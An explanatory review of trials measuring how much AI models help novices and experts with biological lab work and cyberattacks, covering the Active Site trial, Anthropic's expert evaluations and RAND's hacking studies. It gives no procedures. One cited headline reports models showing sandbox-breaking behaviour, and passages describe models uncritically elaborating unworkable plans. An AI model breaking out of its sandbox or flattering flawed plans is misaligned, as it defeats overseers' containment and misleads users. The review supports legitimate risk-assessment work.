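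Few participants finished because they had to pass all three core tasks, and two of those tasks were far harder than the pilot work had suggested. The researchers had expected 58.5% of the control arm to succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the others, only about 1% of the control arm would have passed all three. The actual share was higher, which suggests that a few capable people did well at everything, although the rules also contributed, since nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at cell culture. With numbers this small, one more finisher in the AI arm and one fewer in the control arm would have put the AI arm ahead.

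Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that lets the results on each task inform the estimates for the others and allows for differences in skill between participants. For a "typical" task, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold. The interval for the primary outcome has the same upper end by coincidence.) The model puts the probability that AI helps at all on such a task at 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It would also be a mistake to apply the 1.42 separately to each of three steps and multiply. That would predict nearly three times as many completions with AI, whereas the same model's estimate for the core sequence is 1.32.

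The AI arm also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step of cloning. (Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because whoever reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a small early lead can persist through the later steps. A model that accounts for the order of the steps puts the probability that AI helped people advance between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture, where the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the AI arm and 63% of the control arm succeeded at cell culture, a statistically significant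 difference.

### How much of the gain carried over

If the effect at the computer had carried over in full to the laboratory, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have raised the completion rate there from 6.6% to about 23%, or 17 of the 77 people in the AI arm. Only four finished, and most experts had expected a bigger effect than the trial found. The trial was too small to detect a doubling of the odds, but it was large enough to make a fourfold increase very unlikely, and its interval also excludes an uplift of 10 percentage points on the whole sequence. A forecaster who had used the VCT scores to measure what novices could do at the bench should therefore lower the estimate considerably.

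However, the size of the gap depends on the task and the measure. AI raised the success rate in cell culture by about 14 percentage points, as much as the average gain on the computer tasks. But the risk ratio was 1.25 for cell culture and about 3.5 for the computer tasks, mainly because more than half of the control arm could already culture cells, while novices without AI could answer only one question in twenty. The gain was smaller on the harder laboratory tasks, which determine whether someone finishes.

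### Why good answers led to few finished experiments

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, and these have different implications for future models. If people lack hands-on skills that text can't teach, better chatbots won't help much. But if the models gave wrong advice, the next generation may give less of it.

The main evidence that tacit knowledge matters is that both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. One would expect this if people need to watch a technique before they can do it. But the AI arm divided its use between three companies' models, with OpenAI's producing 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%, so comparing YouTube with each separately understates how useful people found AI as a whole. In the control arm, people who searched YouTube more did somewhat better at cell culture, while in the AI arm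 searching more made almost no difference. Perhaps a chatbot can partly replace a video, but chance could easily produce a difference this large between the arms.

Tacit knowledge does not explain the differences between tasks well. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet over half of the novices without AI managed it, and AI seems to have helped most on this task. Cloning was the only task on which the group with AI did worse, and much of the difficulty in cloning was intellectual, because participants had to analyse DNA sequences and choose the right fragments and materials.

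In the chat logs, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People in the AI arm submitted their first request for materials sooner than people in the control arm, but they weren't any quicker to submit a correct one. An expert might have noticed the mistakes, but a novice who doesn't know what a correct answer looks like can only test the model's answer by trying it, and loses an attempt if it is wrong.

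Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in computer-based tasks. Although 83% of participants with AI tried to verify what the models told them, those who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. Equally confident people without AI were right about 35% of the time, so AI improved participants' judgement, but not enough to make confidence a useful guide. Errors matter more in a sequence of tasks where every stage must work, because one wrong answer can ruin the whole result instead of affecting a single question.

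Weak elicitation, meaning that people failed to get out of the models what the models could provide, is harder to assess. Participants in the AI arm wrote 23 prompts a day on average, so they weren't ignoring the tool. But their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and 40% never uploaded a photograph, even though a picture of failing cells is an obvious thing to ask about. (The count leaves out pictures sent to Claude.) If weak elicitation were the main problem, one might expect heavier users to do better. Hong and colleagues found no significant sign of this for cell culture, the only task with enough successes for the analysis:

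| Trait or behaviour | Odds ratio for success at cell culture | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More text exchanged with the models | 1.39 | 0.71 to 2.73 |
| More images uploaded | 0.95 | 0.59 to 1.52 |
| More prior experience with language models | 1.05 | 0.75 to 1.48 |
| Higher score on a non-verbal reasoning test | 1.91 | 1.24 to 2.94 |

*Each odds ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation. The first two rows cover the AI arm only.*

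They take this as evidence against a simple relationship between the amount of AI use and success. It is only weak evidence against the elicitation explanation, because the first interval allows for a large benefit, people who are stuck probably ask more questions, and frequent users can still write bad prompts. The trial had no group of skilled users, so nobody knows how much these models could have helped novices if someone skilled had written the prompts. The reasoning test did predict success. Participants scored about 115 on average, compared with 100 for the general population, so although they were novices in biology, they were quicker than most people at solving unfamiliar problems.

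Zhang and colleagues also ran the models alone on computer-based tasks, which shows how much performance was lost to poor elicitation. They found that people who deferred more to the models scored higher. But deference helps only when the model is right, and in the cloning task it would have led people to order the wrong materials sooner.

The tests probably also contributed to the gap. A specialist writes each VCT question, describing the failed experiment in the right vocabulary and leaving out irrelevant details. Someone at a bench has to notice the problem and decide which details to report, and Hong and colleagues point out that novices may not know what to ask. The VCT also measures something other than bench skill, since novices with AI averaged 28% on it and virologists only 22%. Fewer than one in five novices with AI reached the laboratory pass mark for virus production, which the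 researchers had set to match what their own staff could achieve.

Of these explanations, wrong advice that novices could not recognize has the most direct support, at least for cloning. Hong and colleagues note that newer AI tools built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing sequences. If those errors held people back, a better model could remove the obstacle without teaching anyone manual skill, so the null result may not be a lasting limit. Virus production is different, because the AI arm did slightly better there and still mostly failed.

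### What the trial made easier and what it made harder

A trial removes some obstacles that a real attacker would face and adds some of its own. Each difference can distort the success rates, the uplift or both.

| Feature of the trial | Success rates compared with reality | Uplift compared with reality |
|---|---|---|
| Equipped laboratory, materials in stock | Too high | Too low if AI helps people set up a laboratory |
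| Separate tasks, with cloning simplified | Too high | Unclear |
| A virus that is simpler to make than influenza | Too high | Unclear |
| 156 hours in all, with no study at home | Too low | Could be either |
| No questions to other people | Too low | Probably too high |
| Four hours of AI training, no specialized tools | Too low in the AI arm | Too low |
| Safety classifiers off | Too high in the AI arm for ordinary users | Too high for ordinary users |

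The ban on outside help could exaggerate the effect of AI. Participants could read forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. When an experiment failed, only participants with a chatbot could ask for advice. Outside the trial, people in the control arm could post a question on a biology forum, which would probably make the difference between the arms smaller. But an attacker might not ask for fear of attracting attention, in which case the trial's rule is realistic.

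The time limit could distort the measured uplift in either direction. The AI arm had got further by the end, so it might have completed more tasks with a few more months, in which case the trial understated the uplift. But if AI mainly saves time, the deadline exaggerates its value, because the control arm would eventually have completed the same tasks. When the study ended, the success rates for cell culture were 69% in the AI arm and 55% in the control arm, and the data don't show whether the control arm would have caught up.

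The missing materials and equipment matter more for the absolute danger. Hong and colleagues say their results don't show that novices could set up a working laboratory or complete a project from start to finish, because participants never had to join the tasks together. The control arm's 6.6% completion rate therefore probably overestimates what a lone novice could do in the same number of hours, though it may underestimate what someone could do in a year. In METR's account of the lessons from the trial, Luca Righetti, who helped run it, says we don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. He suggests that underestimation deserves particular attention in safety testing, because users learn slowly and outside developers may take months to build tools around a new model.

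### Smaller laboratory studies

Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, had run a much smaller trial with an earlier model, which Romero-Severson and colleagues report in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab spent three days trying to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1. One person in the internet-only group and three in the o1 group succeeded on their first attempt. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about one time in four.

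After a second attempt, the AI arm had four successes. The paper reports a total of three in the control arm but describes only two. Either way, the numbers are too small to add much to the estimate from Active Site. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both arms and may have hidden part of the uplift.

The observations from the pilot are more useful than the counts. While designing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, expecting beginners to prefer being shown things. People found it distracting and went back to reading text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. The text-only o1 made fewer mistakes of this kind, but its answers were so long that sorting through them slowed people down. If novices lack demonstration, an AI model that can watch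 them work ought to help, but this one was not yet good enough.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a task that most of the control arm can manage leaves little room for improvement. But the core sequence in the Active Site trial was that hard, and since AI didn't transform performance, too few people in either arm finished to measure a modest effect. A very hard task suits a researcher who expects AI to make the difference between failure and success. If the likely effect is a gain of a third or a half, a task that about half of the control arm can complete is much more informative. The pilot paper also suggests dividing the work into segments and letting everyone attempt each one, even after failing the one before. Hong and colleagues' count of completed steps gives some of the same information, but a participant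 who never got cells to grow could not try to produce a virus.

The UK AI Security Institute reported more striking results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using AI are almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. It found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that models are much better than experts with doctorates at helping people troubleshoot experiments. The report also compares models with such experts at generating laboratory protocols.

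The fivefold figure is for writing a protocol, even though the institute used a wet lab in testing it. It is closer to what Zhang and colleagues measured than to completing a laboratory task, and it agrees well with their results. The statement that novices can succeed at hard tasks is about laboratory work, but it doesn't measure uplift unless we know how many would have succeeded without the model. In the Active Site trial, five novices without AI and four with it completed all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues cite the institute's report among the few earlier hands-on studies, which were either small or short. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The institute's findings are a reason to think that AI helps with parts of the work, but they don't show how often it enables a novice to finish.

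### When somebody else does the bench work

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia author, concludes from the two February studies that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. The cloning result complicates this, because many of the mistakes there were intellectual. The commentary also suggests that a novice could use AI to design an experiment and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out, which neither study tested. The novice's lack of manual skill would then hardly matter, and the computer-based results might be a better guide than the laboratory results. The people running the laboratory would be a new obstacle, because they might ask what the work is for. The weight a misuse estimate should give each study therefore depends partly on how easily a stranger can get such work done without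 scrutiny, which no uplift trial measures.

Both studies also describe models that companies have since replaced. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the laboratory trial, and the AI arm had GPT-5 for only about the last two of the eight weeks. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use between them. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than his figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and he says finding people able to run such studies is harder than paying for them. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial as models improve. The figures for the control arm should stay useful for longer than those for the AI arm, because novices with only a search engine and YouTube are unlikely to improve nearly as fast as novices with AI.

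## What the trials show about expert actors

The participants in the Active Site trial had hardly ever worked in a laboratory, and some critics argue that it therefore studied the wrong people. They worry less about complete beginners than about someone who already knows a good deal of biology and lacks one skill, one piece of equipment or one difficult step. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Experts start nearer to success than novices, so a little help may be enough.
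2. Experts can tell a good answer from a bad one, so they get more out of the same model.
3. Experts will therefore reach a dangerous level of capability first, perhaps years before any trial shows novices succeeding.
4. The worst outcomes require original research, which novices can't do even with a chatbot.

If this is right, finding no uplift among novices is only weak evidence that the risk of catastrophic misuse is low, and a developer that waits for novices to succeed before strengthening its safeguards will act too late.

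### Do experts get there first?

An expert attacker needs help with fewer steps than a novice, but also has less to gain from AI. Someone who would succeed 80% of the time without AI can gain at most 20 percentage points, and some virologists could probably make a dangerous virus today without any help. This suggests that AI helps people in between most, because they know enough to use advice and still need it. The evidence for this is thin. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, biologists gained more than students, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. When more than a dozen specialists tested the model Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic in 2026, several found that it helped most where they knew least. One warned that this impression may be partly an illusion, because people struggle to spot errors outside their field.

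There is some evidence that experts are better at judging a model's answers. When Anthropic tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while others tended to carry the errors forward. But a doctorate may not be enough to catch them. In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists using Mythos Preview wrote virus protocols with an average of 4.3 critical failures, while the model working alone, with extra tools, averaged 4.0. If the biologists had been good at catching the model's mistakes, their protocols should have been better than the ones it wrote alone. Catching those mistakes probably takes experience with the particular technique, which far fewer people have than a doctorate in biology.

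Experts are also few. If the wish to kill large numbers of people is equally rare at every level of education, most people who have it will be untrained, because most people are untrained. Defenders of the argument reply that timing matters more than numbers, since experts will get dangerous help from a model well before novices do. Both sides may be right. A developer deciding when to add safeguards needs to know who could first misuse a model, while anyone estimating the yearly probability of an attack also has to consider how many people are in each group.

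Experts rarely want to cause mass harm, and they have careers to lose, but there are exceptions. The US Justice Department concluded that a senior scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology.

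The case for studying experts is strongest for the rarest and largest disasters, including any that could threaten human survival. Published work describes how to make known viruses, but designing something worse takes research, and no trial suggests that a chatbot can enable a beginner to do that research. Novices are still relevant to an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, because a known pathogen might be enough to cause one.

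### Trained biologists with Claude

The trials most relevant to this argument come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In the most informative one, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders scored each protocol out of 96 points and checked 18 places where a mistake would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic gave participants a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards, so refusals can't explain the results.

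| Model | People with the model | Internet-only group | Average score | Critical failures with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 1.97 times the internet-only score | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6 | | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | The same 6 | 0.64 of full marks, against 0.37 | 4.3 |

Anthropic reports that the protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those of the internet-only group, but doesn't say who graded them or whether the graders knew which ones had AI help. The trial had 28 human participants. The sometimes-cited figure of 33 includes five runs of the model alone. With six people in the control group, one unusually good or bad biologist could shift the baseline noticeably. The Opus 4.6 group made more critical mistakes than the Opus 4.5 group despite having the newer model. However, it had three days to fit in its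 16 hours, while the Opus 4.5 group had four, and with ten people in each group the difference may be due to chance. The later improvement to 4.3 therefore also warrants some caution.

The ratios of 1.97 and, for Mythos Preview, 0.64 / 0.37 = 1.73 compare scores, not risks, so it would be a mistake to multiply an attacker's probability of success by them. In the Mythos Preview trial, nobody in any group wrote a complete protocol, and the best one still had two critical failures. Zero successes out of 12 is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate of up to about 26%, so the trial can't rule out that an occasional biologist would succeed. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic says is difficult for experts too.

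A simplified calculation shows how scores could improve steadily before the success rate rises suddenly. If the 18 points are equally hard and failing one doesn't affect the others, an average of 4.3 failures means about a 76% chance of passing each point and about a 0.7% chance of passing all 18. Anthropic had decided to regard an average below 1.8 failures as notable. At 1.8, the chance of passing every point would be 15%, about twenty times higher, although the average would have fallen by only two and a half failures. Real failures tend to cluster in the weaker protocols, so the exact numbers mean little. But the average number of failures would already be falling while no one had yet succeeded, so a forecaster who looks only at whether anyone succeeded would get little warning.

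In a more open-ended trial, Anthropic had ten such biologists use Mythos Preview to draw up plans involving a catastrophic biological agent. External experts judged that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and that the results were much like those for earlier models. They noted cases where the model's output elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without any criticism of it. Anthropic describes no control arm, so "uplift" here is the experts' opinion of how much the model contributed. The specialists who tested the model produced plans that they themselves judged largely feasible. But Anthropic assumes that such specialists can find credible routes to catastrophic harm without the model, which supports the reply that they need help least.

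### Teams, and a crop disease

In June 2026, Anthropic reported several further exercises with Claude Mythos 5. In one, five teams planned catastrophic scenarios. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models, whose inclusion helped guard against poor prompting. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. In another trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but three people give only a rough idea of what chemists can do without the model.

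In April, Anthropic said the virus-protocol trial tested whether models help "human experts", but in June it called people with similar qualifications "non-experts" because they didn't specialize in weapons or the relevant pathogens. A headline about "expert uplift" may therefore refer to people a specialist would consider beginners.

Anthropic considers a trial on a harmless task its strongest evidence of expert-level help. Six biologists, each paired with a skilled user of language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Three were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists, and all had access to Mythos 5. Two of the generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams. Anthropic concluded that access to the model may have cancelled the specialists' advantage.

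This is weak evidence because there were only six teams. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. In September, Anthropic reported a repeat of the exercise with Mythos 5.1, in which two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams and graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart. The two exercises suggest that specialists and generalists perform similarly when both have a model. Neither exercise included teams without AI, so they don't show how large the gap would be without it. Seven of nine participants in the second exercise said the task would have been impossible without the model, but people can't reliably judge what they would have done without a tool they have just used.

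The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes a newer version of the exercise with two tasks and 16 participants on each. One task concerned viruses that infect bacteria, and a team of specialists in these viruses wrote the highest-rated report. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. For the crop task with the older Mythos 5, the average estimate had been 72.5 days, with individual estimates from 40 to 95. These estimates depend too much on the task and the grader to show a trend from one exercise to the next.

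### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and actors with much greater resources.

As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, while saying each time that it is hard to be confident whether a model has. The trials don't establish that any of them has. If biologists with doctorates couldn't write a complete protocol with Mythos Preview, people with less training would presumably have done no better. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* makes the stronger claim that Fable 5, the more restricted public version of Mythos 5, could provide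 a malicious actor with capabilities available nowhere else, but neither statement is a measured success rate.

CB-1, the threshold for people with basic training, came first, although the argument about experts seems to predict the reverse. The two thresholds involve different tasks, and the one that defines CB-2 is much harder. Experts may well still be the first to benefit on any given task.

The definition of CB-2 changed between April and June 2026:

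| | April (Mythos Preview) | June (Mythos 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Help required | Significantly helps threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Damage | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Catastrophic |
| Anthropic's verdict | Not reached | Not reached, but near the border |

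In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". Read literally, the April definition of significant help seems to cover this. But Anthropic had already said in April that a literal reading would cover many models that merely make people more productive. It said that it had in mind something like constant access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the wording. So it doesn't appear to have changed the standard merely to clear Mythos 5. However, a model judged not to have reached CB-2 may still give experts meaningful help.

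Anthropic reached the verdict mainly because Mythos 5 rarely had original ideas and often pursued flawed plans instead of challenging them. The company reached the same verdict for Mythos 5.1, citing similar weaknesses, and for Mythos 5.2. Of the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero out of four. With panels this small, a verdict can depend on who agrees to take part.

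These are a developer's judgements about its own products. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2. It criticizes Anthropic for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts and for not asking third parties to check its conclusions about chemical and biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi accepts the verdict on the newer model but raises a more basic objection, asking what result would have changed the verdict and doubting that the method would detect a dangerous model in advance. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design (which ran the crop exercise for Mythos 5.1) tested the newer model before its release. Anthropic still decides whether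 the results cross its threshold.

### What a laboratory trial of experts would need

All of this evidence concerns written work. By mid-2026, nobody appears to have published a trial that measured how much AI helps experts in a wet lab. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and according to METR's account of it, a trial of expert teams would be harder because experts are harder to recruit, success in original research is harder to define, and dual-use research demands closer oversight. METR nevertheless argues that such trials are feasible and that researchers should start piloting designs now.

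Recruitment is harder partly because experts differ so much. A trial can treat two people who have never cultured a cell as roughly interchangeable, but not a recent graduate and a virologist with twenty years' experience. Random assignment still works with large groups, but with a dozen people per arm, one arm may get the better scientists by chance. In a crossover design, each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, so the trial compares experts with themselves. Half would start with AI so that practice didn't favour either condition.

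A trial with two separate arms needs about 128 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. A crossover trial needs only about 20 if experts' scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.7. But it takes twice as much of each expert's time, and someone who learns a method from the AI in the first task can still use it in the second. The researchers would also have to find two equally difficult tasks where doing one doesn't help experts do the other.

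Researchers can write a marking scheme in advance for a known procedure, but not for original research. Experts can grade a research proposal, but Anthropic notes that it couldn't test whether the biological designs its models produced would work. A trial of original research would need a harmless problem with solutions that researchers can test by experiment. One candidate comes from Anthropic's tests with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. Models study measurements of some RNA sequences and design new ones intended to perform better, and Dyno scores the designs against unpublished data. Dyno has results from 57 people with strong backgrounds in machine learning and biology. On average, Mythos Preview scored higher than three-quarters of them, and one attempt by Mythos 5 produced a better design than the best human's.

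So far these tests have compared people with models working alone, and *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the people had two to ten times the models' resources. Randomly assigning similar specialists to work with or without a model would make this an uplift trial with an objective score, but it would show only whether AI improves one kind of design work, which is a small part of a weapons programme. The crop exercise covers more of the planning but depends on graders. Researchers will probably need both kinds of task, because a safe problem with a clear answer tends to leave out the judgement that original research requires.

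Trials of teams need many more people, because each team produces only one result. The two-arm comparison above would need 128 teams of three, or 384 people. Anthropic's five teams provide five observations, however many hours their members worked. A smaller trial could still be useful if it recorded where teams got stuck, who noticed errors and whether the AI helped them recover.

### From one expert to a programme

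Even a good trial of individual experts would not show what a team or a state could do. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) give a simple model of the difference in *Who Should We Fear More*. They treat an attack as a chain of steps, all of which an actor must complete, and assume that a few powerful actors are each more likely to succeed at any step than the many weak ones. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 weak actors each have a 30% chance at each step, that 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance, and that all of them try.

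| Steps in the chain | Expected successes among 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes among 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 270 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 3.5 |

When an attack requires many steps, a successful one most likely comes from a strong actor, even though weak actors are a thousand times as numerous, but when it requires few, it most likely comes from a weak actor. Sandberg and Nelson draw the same conclusion from their model. The choice between novice and expert trials therefore depends partly on how many difficult steps remain. If AI or a commercial service removed several steps, novices could quickly become the main concern.

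They also find that when steps differ in difficulty, success depends largely on the hardest one, which is a problem for any average measure of uplift. Anthropic's Mythos 5 teams reported the least help with acquiring and producing an agent. If those are the hardest steps, large gains on other steps would change the outcome much less than the average gain would suggest.

A programme also differs from an individual because it can try again. If AI raised the chance of passing each of ten steps from 30% to 40% per try, a lone attacker with one try at each step would become about eighteen times more likely to complete the chain, but the chance would rise only from 0.0006% to 0.01%. A programme with ten tries at each step would go from about 75% to 94%. Because such a programme would probably succeed without AI, the main benefit may be the time and money it saves, which a trial with a fixed deadline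 and a score at the end could easily fail to measure.

A group can have trained people and still fail to use their skills. Aum Shinrikyo had graduates in the relevant sciences, plenty of money, and property where it could work in private, yet its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s apparently made nobody ill. Its scientists might have done well in a trial that gave them separate tasks, and we would still have learned little about the programme. It is also unclear how a modern AI model would have affected the group. The model could have answered questions that the group couldn't safely put to outsiders. But if it elaborated on bad ideas without challenging them, as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's tests, it might have encouraged the group to persist with a plan that was never going to work.

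States differ even more from the people in the trials. A state programme can employ specialists, work for years instead of 16 hours, and test designs in its own laboratories. Without AI, it would still have its existing staff, so people who have only the internet are the wrong baseline. The uplift could be smaller than in the trials because the staff already know much of the information the model provides, or larger because they can test its suggestions and discard the bad ones.

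Safeguards may also do less to stop a state than to stop an individual. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, and organisations must apply for access to the less restricted Mythos version. But Anthropic acknowledged in June that a determined and sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the biological capabilities of Mythos 5 without safeguards, for example by stealing the model.

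## How soon new models overtake a result in cybersecurity

Companies have already replaced most of the models in these trials, so a misuse estimate depends on how long the results stay true. This is easiest to test in cybersecurity, because researchers can give a new model last year's hacking challenges in an afternoon, while repeating a laboratory trial takes months. RAND did this in 2026 with the challenges from its own trial and got a completely different result.

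### An hour without the model, then an hour with it

Meta, which develops the open-weight Llama models, ran an early study with 62 of its employees (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). Half were experts in offensive security (breaking into systems), and the other half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each person spent an hour on a simulated attack with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B. The researchers counted how many phases of each attack people completed.

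The non-experts completed 22% more phases with the model and spent about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with it and saved less than two minutes on each. Neither group's results differed significantly between the two hours, and no non-expert finished either attack.

Everyone worked for an hour without Llama 3 and then for an hour with it, so any improvement in the second hour could have come from the model, from practice, or from both. If the model adds U phases and practice adds L, the difference between the hours is U + L, and recruiting more participants would not separate the two effects. If half the participants had used the model first, practice would have helped them in the hour without it, and their measured gain from the model would have been U − L. Averaging the two groups' gains would then have given U.

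The non-experts' 22% could therefore come entirely from practice, but it could also be too low. Wan and colleagues mention that some second sessions may have run into scheduled meetings, and that people may have hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted observers to see the complete output. These effects bias the figure in opposite directions, so we can't correct it by guessing.

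Wan and colleagues at Meta also tested Llama 3 without a human. In 85 runs against a Windows server with known vulnerabilities, the model was good at identifying running services, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. They rated the risk of autonomous attacks as low but noted that they hadn't tried more elaborate prompting or agent software.

### Chatbots for 157 people

RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided order effects by assigning each participant to a single arm. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that make up an intrusion. Half of the participants could use leading models of the time as chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

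Aguirre and colleagues found mostly insignificant differences in how many people completed a chain with and without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. On the harder chains, almost nobody in either arm succeeded.

The paper describes the evidence that novices gain more as limited, and a rough calculation supports this. If the participants were split evenly between novices and technical people, each comparison would have about 39 people per arm and a margin of error of around 20 points either way. The difference between the two groups' uplifts would have a margin of error of around 30 points, and the observed difference was 13 points.

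AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the model seems to have given people some basic skills or the motivation to continue. Completion rates may understate how much this matters for a misuse estimate, because someone who would have given up in the first hour now keeps trying and may learn enough to succeed in a later attempt. RAND therefore advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

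Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. These figures are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If some slow participants finished only because they had AI, they lowered the AI arm's average speed, and the true gain was larger. Refusals also held people back. Half of the AI arm met them, and a fifth of the arm needed three or more follow-ups.

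A smaller study points in the same direction. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, either with code written by mid-2025 models or with the internet only. (A "script kiddie" is a low-skilled attacker who relies on other people's tools.) Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, comparing the groups task by task, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The evidence in 2025 therefore suggested that AI helped beginners get started but seldom helped them finish.

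### The same challenges with an agent

In June 2026, four weeks after RAND published the trial, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a retest. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Claude Code is an agent, so the model can run commands on a computer, read the results and decide what to do next without a person relaying messages.

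| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries out the attack | A person, advised by a chatbot in the AI arm | An agent, with a person restarting stuck processes |
| Models | Leading models of August 2025 and earlier | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Comparison | People without AI | None |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished | The agents solved every challenge |

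The whole exercise cost less than $20 in model fees, and the researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, the month after the trial ended. By May, the trial was therefore out of date as a description of what AI could do for an attacker.

The trial and the retest can both be true because they measured different things. The trial measured assistance, or how much better people do when a model advises them, while the retest measured delegation, or whether a model can do the job after a person hands it over. A person using a chatbot can ask the wrong question, misunderstand the answer or carry it out incorrectly, and delegation avoids these errors. In the computer-based biology study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them.

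Sperisen and colleagues changed both the generation of the model and the way people used it, so their result can't show how much each contributed. A trial that gave people agents in late 2025 might already have found large uplift if the agent software made most of the difference, but would have found little if the newer models did.

The retest does not measure uplift for novices, because RAND researchers supervised the agents. Comparing its results with the trial's control arm would show success on the harder chains rising from almost none to all, an uplift of nearly 100 percentage points. RAND's claim that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same is plausible, but some beginners would fail to install the software, and others might not notice that it had stopped working. A trial that gave agents to novices would settle this at modest cost.

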